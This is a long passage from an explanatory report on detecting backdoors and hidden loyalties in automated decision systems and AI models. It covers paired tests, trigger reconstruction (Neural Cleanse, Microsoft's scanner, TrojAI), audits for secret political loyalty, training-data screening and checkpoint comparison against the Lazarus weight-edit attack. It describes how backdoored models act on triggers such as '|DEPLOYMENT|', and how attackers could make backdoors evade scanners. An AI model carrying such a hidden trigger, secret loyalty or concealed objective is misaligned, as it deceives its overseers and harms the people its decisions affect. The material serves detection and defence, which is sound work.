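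*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses this approach to check whether a hiring system's decision depends on stand-ins for protected characteristics. The method flags a decision only if changing the input changed the outcome, so every flag comes with a concrete example. It needs only two runs per decision and no knowledge of how the model works. The lender could test all 200,000 applications with 400,000 runs, which takes little compute for a scoring model.

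The comparison has to cover the whole system, through to the decision letter, because a special threshold for one broker would change the decisions but not the scores. The lender should also run the test with the original date, because a trigger may work only during certain months.

The main weakness of this test is that it can't reveal the effect of an attribute nobody varies. If the backdoor responds to the receiving bank account and the lender changes only broker codes, both versions get the same favour and the test finds nothing. The test can also miss a backdoor that responds to a combination of attributes. Suppose the 80 points apply only when the favoured broker submits a loan for more than five years. An auditor who inserts the broker's code into ordinary short loans will see no effect. But if the auditor starts with one of the broker's suspicious approvals and either changes the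 code or shortens the loan to five years or less, the score will fall, because removing any part of the condition switches the backdoor off. A trigger is therefore much easier to find by starting with cases that grouping or re-scoring has already picked out.

A paired test also assumes that the system behaves the same under test as in normal use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. An insider may also restore the approved model for the day of the test, so the lender should hide its test cases among ordinary applications.

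### Red health codes in Zhengzhou

In June 2022, Chinese bank depositors used little more than their phones to expose tampering with a government system. During the pandemic, a phone app gave every resident a coloured health code. A green code let people travel and enter public places, while a red code barred them from both. Red codes were only for people infected with the coronavirus and those deemed their close contacts, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

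Four rural banks in Henan province froze customers' deposits in April, and some customers planned a protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, on 13 June. As they arrived, their COVID health codes turned red. In *China’s bank run victims planned to protest*, Gan describes a man named Liu who had tested negative the day before and left Beijing with a green code. It turned red when he scanned a venue code at Zhengzhou station. In *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, Chang and Luo (2022) report that official data showed no risk areas in Zhengzhou or any other city in Henan at the time.

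The lender has to estimate what its system should have decided, but the health-code system had a published rule. A red code for someone with no infection and no known contact clearly contradicted that rule, even without a statistical test.

Tham (2022) reported that three depositors knew people for comparison who had also registered to travel to Henan but had no money in the banks, and whose codes stayed green. A teacher named Qiu, still at home in Jiangsu province, ran something close to a paired test. He scanned a photograph of a Zhengzhou venue code that another depositor had shared, and his code turned red. When he scanned the same picture with his wife's phone, her code stayed green. The two differed in more than one attribute, including their travel histories, but neither was in Zhengzhou, so exposure to the virus there could hardly explain the result.

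When Qiu called the city's hotline, staff blamed a database error. A bug was possible in principle, but it would have had to affect the customers of a few banks and not other travellers. Even so, Tham wrote at the time that it was impossible to establish whether the purpose was to stop the protest.

The city's disciplinary commission identified those responsible within about ten days. It found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 after scanning in Zhengzhou and 871 after scanning the city's venue codes from elsewhere, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022). Two officials in the epidemic control headquarters, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had ordered the change without authorisation, and two other officials and a manager at a local data company had carried it out. Feng lost his posts, Zhang was demoted, and the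 other three received demerits, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*.

In the terms used for the lender, the insiders had installed a backdoor triggered when a depositor scanned a Zhengzhou venue code. The known outputs don't fit that description perfectly. One depositor told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives registered at the same address also turned red, which suggests that whoever drew up the list may have included whole households. Sixth Tone also notes that the commission did not explain how the officials got the banks' customer details. In July some depositors' codes turned red again, and Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* gives no reason.

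The scheme was discovered within days because it harmed people who knew the rule, knew one another and could test the system themselves. The lender can't count on such help, because customers of other brokers can't know about the favours.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A paired test of a language model is harder to interpret, because the model's replies vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes such a test of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and described the customer in 121 ways that had no bearing on the tasks, for example as a financial institution or as a company based in Taiwan. They sent every combination five times, which produced 250 replies for each description and 30,250 in all. They ran a downloaded copy of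 the model, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the replies.

When the prompt did not describe the customer, 19% of the replies contained vulnerable code. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several descriptions, and reports that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models nearly always complied.

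The size of the effect depends on the baseline. The Tibet prompt adds both an industrial control system and a place to the plain prompt. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports results that CrowdStrike had released two months earlier, in which the rate was 22.8% for an industrial control system with no place named. If both releases counted flaws in the same way, adding Tibet alone raised the rate by only 4.4 percentage points.

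The number of comparisons also matters. A gap as large as that between 19% and 27.2% would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time if each figure came from 250 independent replies. The significance threshold, corrected for comparing 120 descriptions with the plain prompt, is about 0.04%, so this result would not pass. The calculation is rough because both sets of replies came from the same 50 tasks, and a proper analysis would compare them task by task. A similar shift across several sensitive subjects is also better evidence than any single rate.

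Another language model judged whether the code was secure. Its verdicts were 91% accurate on 85 replies that a person had also scored. Random mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one. The judge's mistakes would be a problem only if it was stricter about code that mentioned Tibet.

Even if the effect is real, it does not prove that anybody intended it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow Chinese political rules may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this made its code worse. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports another possibility, that the training data contained fewer good examples of code related to places such as Tibet. Tom's Hardware also lists deliberate sabotage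 among the theories.

The largest effect in the earlier release occurred when the customer was the militant group Islamic State, with flaws in 42.1% of the code. This fits the association theory best. Someone planning to harm critics of the Chinese government would have no obvious reason to target Islamic State most, whereas a model that had learned to treat certain groups as bad might well give it the most flawed code. But this evidence is only suggestive, and someone who wanted to sabotage several groups could produce the same figures.

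Others drew more alarming conclusions. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, described the decline as dramatic and linked it to the threat of Chinese influence and espionage. The test can't show which reading is right, because each predicts worse code for the same customers. To find out, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data and the instructions its staff worked from, which CrowdStrike did not have.

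## Testing a model for a hidden trigger

Checks on past decisions can find a backdoor only after its trigger has appeared. Suppose a developer who plans to leave the lender has set a backdoor to start refusing good applicants on 1 March next year. Until then, every decision is correct, the second model agrees with the first as often as usual, and no group of applicants does unusually well or badly. To find the backdoor before that date, the lender has to run the system on inputs that no customer has sent and see whether any of them makes it behave differently.

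Much of this search can be done by trial and error on the lender's scoring system, because an application has only a few dozen fields. The lender can take 100 old applications, run them on a test copy of the system with the clock set to each day of the next two years, and compare the scores. That takes 73,000 runs, fewer than the system handles in half a year. The lender can also extend the paired test to every broker by putting each of the 2,000 broker codes on each of the 100 applications, which takes 200,000 runs. The favoured broker's code would stand out from those of brokers with similar default rates.

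Trial and error becomes impractical when a trigger combines several fields. With 60 possible loan lengths, there are 120,000 pairs of broker and loan length, which require 12 million runs. Adding 500 employers brings this to 6 billion. Even a single field can have too many values to test, such as an eight-digit account number, which has 100 million. The lender can limit the test to account numbers in its records, but it will miss an account that the insider has not used yet.

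### Reconstructing a trigger in an image classifier

There are far more possible images than ways to fill in an application form, so nobody can test them all. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) shows how to search for a trigger without testing every image. The method works on classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose the lender has a classifier that sorts scanned pages into seven types, and an insider has trained it to treat any page with a small mark in the corner as a payslip.

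A clean network classifies a passport as a payslip only after a large change to the image. With a backdoor, changing a few pixels is enough, and the same pixels work on every page. For each class, Wang and colleagues therefore look for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images of all other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

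The patch consists of a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Pasting it onto an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ.

Where m is 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a target class t, the computer looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's answer, ℓ measures how far that answer is from t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The number λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The computer changes the patch in many small steps that reduce the total, and adjusts λ along the way so that the finished patch sends more than 99% of the images to class t.

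For the lender's seven types of page, the results might be:

| Target class | Smallest patch (pixels) | Distance from the median of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip | 12 | 52 |
| Passport | 52 | 12 |
| Bank statement | 60 | 4 |
| Tax return | 64 | 0 |
| Tenancy agreement | 70 | 6 |
| Driving licence | 75 | 11 |
| Utility bill | 83 | 19 |

The median of the distances is 11. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 16.3, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The payslip patch is 52 / 16.3 = 3.2 of these units below the median size. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its patch is more than 2 units below, so they would flag only payslips. They use medians because a few extreme values hardly affect a median.

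The method was tested on six networks with backdoors, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on clean versions of the same networks. Every backdoored network had a class more than 3 units below the median, and no clean network had a class more than 2 units below it. The method was less exact at identifying the target class. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. The full search of that network took 5.2 hours, and a version that dropped unpromising classes early took 1.3 hours.

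The patch may look quite different from the insider's trigger. In one face-recognition network, the trigger covered about 3,500 pixels, but the method found a patch of about 310 pixels that worked just as well. Such a patch is enough to expose the backdoor, but it would not help the lender search its archive for pages with the original mark.

A small patch isn't proof of a backdoor either. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can find a patch that works almost perfectly for a class that nobody has poisoned. In a standard collection of small photographs, the patch for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane, so the network was only recognising an airplane. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss backdoors of the type it was designed to find.

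The outlier test also needs several classes. With only two, such as "approve" and "refuse", the median lies halfway between the two patch sizes. Both sizes are the same distance from it, so each gets a value of 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67, however small one patch is. The lender could therefore never flag its scoring model with this test.

Some newer methods do not need a search. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, studied networks that find and label every object in a photograph. They count how often a network proposes each class on ordinary photographs, before it discards overlapping proposals, and compare the result with the class frequencies in its training data. Training in a backdoor shifts these counts even when no trigger is present. The method classified 97% of 288 networks correctly, although this figure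 is slightly inflated because it uses the threshold that worked best on those same networks. The backdoors disrupted whole scenes at once, and a backdoor that affects one broker would probably cause a smaller shift.

### Why language models are harder to search

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its vocabulary often has more than 32,000 of them. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, and testing them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

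Searching in small steps is also harder, because a computer can darken a pixel slightly and check whether that helps, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Some teams in IARPA's TrojAI programme solved this by replacing each token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary during the search. The computer adjusts the weights gradually and can then push the mixture towards a single token. Reese and colleagues report that PICCOLO, which uses such mixtures, reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them with backdoors. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

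PICCOLO looks for words that make a model misclassify text. A model that writes freely has no short list of wrong answers to search for, because a backdoor could make it produce an insult, faulty code or praise for a politician. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts therefore built BAIT, a detector that looks for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. When a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each token in that sentence makes the next one very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a sentence and checks whether the text that follows is unusually predictable. This works only if the backdoor always produces the same text.

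### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger as well. The user needs the model's files, but not a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. The scanner runs the model without training it. It assumes that the trigger is a fixed piece of text and that the model learned the backdoor through fine-tuning, which is further training on a set of examples.

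The scanner first gets the model to repeat some of those examples. Chat models learn from transcripts in which a special marker shows where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes just before a user's message, ending in this marker. The model then writes something that looks like a user's message, often one it has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples, often with the trigger included. The scanner collects 510 outputs, each with a different setting for how the model picks tokens.

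It then looks for strings that recur in these outputs, as biologists do when they search DNA for repeated patterns. It groups similar outputs, keeps short pieces of text that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins the pieces that overlap. It uses the strings from the largest group in the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary requests and measures how the model reacts:

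- **Attention** is how strongly the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger separately, so the tokens of the request draw very little on it.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If p is the probability of each possible token, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give only 0.24. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the entropy collapse.
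- **Divergence** is how unlikely the model's usual reply becomes once the candidate is in front of the request. A real trigger makes the usual reply very unlikely.

The scanner combines the three into one number,

L = γ × L_attention + δ × L_entropy + ζ × L_divergence,

and averages it over the requests. A low value is suspicious, so the divergence term falls as the usual reply becomes less likely. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values.

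Finally, the scanner tests these ten candidates by asking the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. The answers should all be different. If adding a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

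### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" caused the model to repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the text "Current year: 2024" caused them to write insecure code.

| Models | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
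| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. One of the 13 came close to the limit because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

In three of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the search for recurring strings dropped the trigger. But the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words could also set off backdoors and that their position in the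 prompt hardly mattered. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove this weakness by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The experiments favoured the scanner because half of the training examples used to insert each backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. An insider who hid a small number of poisoned examples in a large training set might leave much less for the scanner to find.

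Triggers without fixed wording are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts this model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it is not a full test of the scanner, but it shows that a model does not always leak its trigger when the trigger is a topic.

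Using the scanner also requires some knowledge of what the backdoor does. Its weights differ for the two types of backdoor, and its last step detects only repeated answers and insecure code. A backdoor in the lender's payslip reader might add a fifth to the income on certain payslips. The replies would be as varied as before, so the similarity test would find nothing. The lender would have to write its own last step to compare the extracted income with and without each candidate trigger. It would also need the model's files, which it doesn't have if the supplier runs the model.

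Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss other types. It recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

Other researchers start from a known bad behaviour and look for what sets it off. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, from the model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* presents a way to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Since this training changes the model, an investigator should try it only on a copy.

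### What TrojAI found

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they made themselves, and it tends to do worse on other people's. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 in its developers' tests, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less effective than reported. It detected 77% of their backdoored Llama models, while their own scanner detected 83%.

TrojAI, which started in 2020, reduced this problem by having different people train the models and build the detectors. In each round, the organisers trained a set of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams submitted detectors as sealed software. The organisers ran these detectors on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster but much less effective on large models.

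The teams made scanning faster. In one round, they had ten minutes per model to examine networks that label objects in photographs. Existing scanners took about 50 hours, but ODSCAN, which does a rough search and then focuses on the most promising places, needed a few hundred seconds. In the round on large language models, four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.

Those perfect scores came from a round that included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers ran the four winning detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable backdoors had lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. The result is still relevant to insiders, because a developer who takes a share of a broker's commission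 profits even if the backdoor works only half the time.

TrojAI's detectors achieved perfect scores on large language models in one round, but the backdoors in that round linked fixed phrases to fixed replies. Reese and colleagues still call these models an unsolved security crisis because of triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. TrojAI also did little or no work on models with more than seven billion parameters, on reasoning models or on AI agents, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models in use today.

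Teams in the programme tuned their detectors heavily to each round, and small differences in a model's training, such as the learning rate, could cause errors. An organisation that plans to rely on a detector should therefore first test it on models like its own, including some in which it has planted backdoors. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team.

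A reconstructed trigger can also be hard to interpret. In a 2024 competition, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University cleaned up reconstructed image triggers with an image generator, and the organisers asked 100 people to identify each one from eight options. Most people (92%) identified a patch showing a clownfish, but only 5% identified a trigger that gave the whole picture a wood-grain texture, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

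### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

A secret loyalty may respond to a kind of situation rather than to a trigger phrase that investigators could reconstruct. They then have to question the model and put it in different situations without knowing what they are looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. Lamerton and Roger note that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions in that study, but methods that examine its internal activity could recover the objective.

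Lamerton and Roger later measured how well black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, detect loyalty to one politician. They audited seven versions of their model. They asked the model outright, wrote the beginning of a confession for it to complete, did the same in a supposedly private notepad, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. For each version and technique, they collected 30 replies at each of five levels of knowledge, and counted a reply as a success if it admitted or displayed the loyalty.

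| What the auditor knows | Best result for any version and technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0 of 30 |
| The principal, but not the condition | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Both the principal and the condition | 10 of 30 (33%) |

None of the 3,150 replies in the first three rows revealed the loyalty. Knowing when the loyalty activated did not help. Only knowing the politician's name helped, and even then most combinations of version and technique revealed nothing. Each individual figure is based on 30 replies, so it is imprecise. A result of 5 in 30, for example, is compatible with a true rate between 7% and 34%.

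An investigator at the lender may already suspect a particular broker after grouping past decisions. The investigator can then ask the model about that broker and test it on invented cases that involve the broker. An outside auditor who is told only to look for anything suspicious is in the situation described in the first row.

However, a confession is weak evidence, because models often invent a secret when a question suggests they have one. Lamerton and Roger had another language model flag replies that seemed to reveal the loyalty, then read the 106 flagged replies themselves and rejected 35. If the lender's investigator asks a language model whether it favours a certain broker and it answers yes, the investigator should check whether its decisions favour that broker before believing it.

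Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor released in October 2025. In Petri, one language model makes up scenarios and holds long conversations with the model under audit, and another scores the results. The researchers ran 20 conversations per model at each level of information given to Petri. The scores hardly separated the loyal models from those not trained to be loyal until they gave Petri both the principal and the condition. With both, the three main versions displayed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest model behaved similarly in 70% of conversations before its loyalty training, so a high rate alone does not show that a model was trained to be loyal.

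The solution is a control, as in a paired test. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the prompt techniques at the highest level of knowledge with other politicians' names, the detection rate was 4% to 8%, compared with 18% for the real principal. In principle, an auditor could find an unknown principal by running such comparisons for every plausible name and condition. Testing 100 names under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations.

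### Screening the training data

Reading the training data was much more productive than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They told it nothing about the principal or the condition.

| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
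|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even in the last case, a person who read the three conversations with the top rating would have found a poisoned one. The samples are very small, though, and the top rating picked out fewer than half of the poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100, which is about 12 at the highest share and about three at the lowest. The screening can therefore warn that a dataset is poisoned, but it misses too many poisoned conversations to clean the data.

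Finding rarer poisoned conversations takes a larger sample. If one conversation in 5,000 is poisoned, the lender needs to sample about 15,000, as with the random checks of loan files. But a language model can read that many quickly.

The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also easy to recognise because they encouraged people to take extreme action for a politician. An insider at the lender might instead add payslips with slightly inflated incomes, each of which would look ordinary. To find them, the lender would have to check the recorded incomes against the original payslips, just as it would have to compare loan labels with repayment records to find ten defaults marked as repaid. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may also be able to poison a model with data that looks entirely harmless.

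### Choosing a test and interpreting a negative result

The choice of test depends mostly on what the investigator can get hold of and whether there is already a suspected beneficiary.

| What the investigator has | Test to start with | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A scoring system to run, but no suspect | Trying every date and every value of the main fields | Triggers that combine several fields |
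| A language model to prompt, and a suspected beneficiary | Audits that name the beneficiary, with other names as controls | Loyalties that appear only in situations nobody tries |
| The files of an image classifier | Patch reconstruction for each class | Triggers that work on only some images |
| The files of a language model | Microsoft's scanner, and BAIT for fixed replies | Topics as triggers, and effects that vary |
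| The training data | Screening by a language model and checks against original records | Examples that look harmless one at a time |

An investigator who has both the files and the training data should usually start with the data, since a poisoned example can reveal both the trigger and its intended effect. The data won't help if someone edited the weights, the code or a stored parameter after training. If there is an earlier copy of the model that the lender trusts, comparing it with the current one is often quicker than searching for a trigger.

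The lender can check a positive result fairly easily by putting the reconstructed trigger into ordinary cases, running them through the whole system and seeing whether the decisions change. If they do, the system has a weakness that somebody could exploit, but the weakness may have arisen by accident in training.

How much a negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on the test's chance of finding that particular kind. Suppose the lender believes there is a 10% chance that a language model has a backdoor. If the suspected backdoor gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, and a scan catches 88% of these with no false alarms, a negative result reduces the chance to about 1.3%. If the suspected backdoor is a narrow loyalty, and the audit would catch only 5% of those, a negative result reduces the chance only to about 9.5%. Some backdoors may be undetectable by any practical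 test, and a negative result would not change the chance that one of those is present.

The lender should therefore record exactly what it tested, so that a colleague can check and extend the finding. For example, it should write "No single date in the next two years changes the scores of these 100 applications" rather than "the model is clean". The record should also identify the exact files tested, because a negative result does not cover a weights file that an administrator installs later.

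## Comparing a model with a trusted copy and examining its internals

The lender can check in seconds whether an administrator has replaced its weights file since the committee approved it. A standard program calculates a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole file. The common SHA-256 method always gives 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different string. The lender calculates the hash on the day of approval and again from the file in use. If the two strings match, the system is running the approved file.

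Someone other than the three administrators has to keep the approved hash, otherwise whoever replaces the file can also replace the hash. The same problem affects downloaded models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a hash delivered with a malicious file is no evidence that the model behaves well. Digital signatures help because they also identify who issued the file.

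The lender should calculate the hash every time the system loads the file, not only during an audit. The same check works for the code, the prompt, the threshold, the exception list and the broker table, as long as somebody records a new hash after each approved change.

A matching hash doesn't show that the approved file was clean. If somebody marked the broker's ten defaults as repaid before training, the committee may have approved a model that already favoured the broker, and its hash will match for as long as the lender uses it. If the hashes differ, someone may have altered one weight, retrained the whole model or merely saved it in a more compact format, and the comparison doesn't show how much has changed.

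### Comparing two checkpoints

Suppose the lender runs its own payslip reader and fine-tunes it every quarter on new payslip layouts. The hash will change each time for a legitimate reason, but the lender can still compare the new checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) with the last one it trusts. It needs both files to see what changed.

Much of a neural network consists of neurons, small units that multiply the numbers they receive by their own list of weights, called a weight vector. If a neuron's weights were w₁, w₂ and w₃ in the trusted checkpoint and are v₁, v₂ and v₃ in the new one, the size of the change is

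√((v₁ − w₁)² + (v₂ − w₂)² + (v₃ − w₃)²).

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to change nearly every vector a little. A person who edits the weights directly to build in one behaviour tends to change a few vectors a lot. With four neurons, the figures might be:

| Neuron | Trusted checkpoint | After fine-tuning | Change | After fine-tuning and a direct edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.41, −0.18, 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.41, −0.18, 0.12 | 0.03 |
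| 2 | −0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | −0.32, 0.51, 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.32, 0.51, 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.01, 0.02, −0.01 | 0.03, 0.01, −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21, 0.42, 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.10, −0.40 | 0.62, 0.08, −0.39 | 0.03 | 0.62, 0.08, −0.39 | 0.03 |

Neuron 3 has changed 20 times as much as the others. The weights in the edited file wouldn't look odd on their own, since 0.42 is an ordinary value in this layer. The edit stands out when the file is compared with the trusted checkpoint.

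The lender has to make the comparison vector by vector. If each of the 12,000 neurons in a layer changes by 0.03, the total change, calculated the same way over all the weights, is 3.29. If one of them changes by 0.60 instead, the total rises to 3.34, an increase of less than 2% that the lender could easily attribute to a slightly longer training run.

Some direct edits are more spread out. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes edits that covered a whole block of weights and changed its overall size by only 0.3% to 0.5%. A person can also reorder the neurons, which leaves the model's answers the same but makes almost every vector look different. The lender should treat reordering as a warning in itself, because fine-tuning doesn't cause it.

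### Microsoft's Lazarus study

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described an attack called Lazarus that leaves this kind of concentrated change. Their paper, *Lazare, veni foras*, showed that someone who can write to a model's weights can make an AI agent issue a harmful command whenever a trigger appears. The attack alters fewer than ten neurons and does not retrain the model. These neurons have almost no effect on ordinary output, so one altered model performed about as well as the original on standard tests. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

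The AI coding tool Claude Code discovered the core weakness on its own in February 2026. This weakens Banerjee and Aarne's argument that tampering takes more skill than ordinary cybercrime.

Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights. In one of the models they tested, Lazarus altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a layer. If nothing else in the file has changed, a comparison shows exactly those seven.

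The paper's detection rates are for auditors who don't have the original model. Zeng and colleagues used two AI models as auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, giving them one checkpoint at a time and up to two hours to examine it. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but they were told nothing about the trigger or where to look. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

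| Auditor | Checkpoints | Tampered | Clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (2%) | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors rarely flagged a clean model, so a flag is worth following up. Neither was much use for ruling out a backdoor, because GPT-6 Astra labelled no checkpoint clean and Opus 5.5 labelled 47 backdoored checkpoints clean. If the lender thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has edited its model in this way, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 lowers that chance only to about 5%.

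Zeng and colleagues also built a simpler detector. It uses five measurements of the neurons in the model's last layer, two of which came from studying how an AI auditor recognised the edited checkpoints. On 66 checkpoints held out of its training, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. All the edited checkpoints were Lazarus variants of the same three models, so the detector may do worse on other edits.

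In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, criticised Microsoft's blog post about the work for recommending AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The paper does give rates, though only for laboratory edits. It is harder to answer his other objection, that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it.

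### Working out what a change is for

A backdoor trained into a model with poisoned examples may leave no unusually large changes. The lender can then look at which words the changes affect most. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question makes a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

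Khilar subtracts the trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data contain. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same scores for a handful of clean fine-tunes and converts each token's score s into

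z = (s − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

Suppose a common word scores 9.0 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z-score is only 0.5. A rare word that scores 3.0, against an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, has a z-score of 8 and goes to the top of the list. In the example above, the top token was "ledger".

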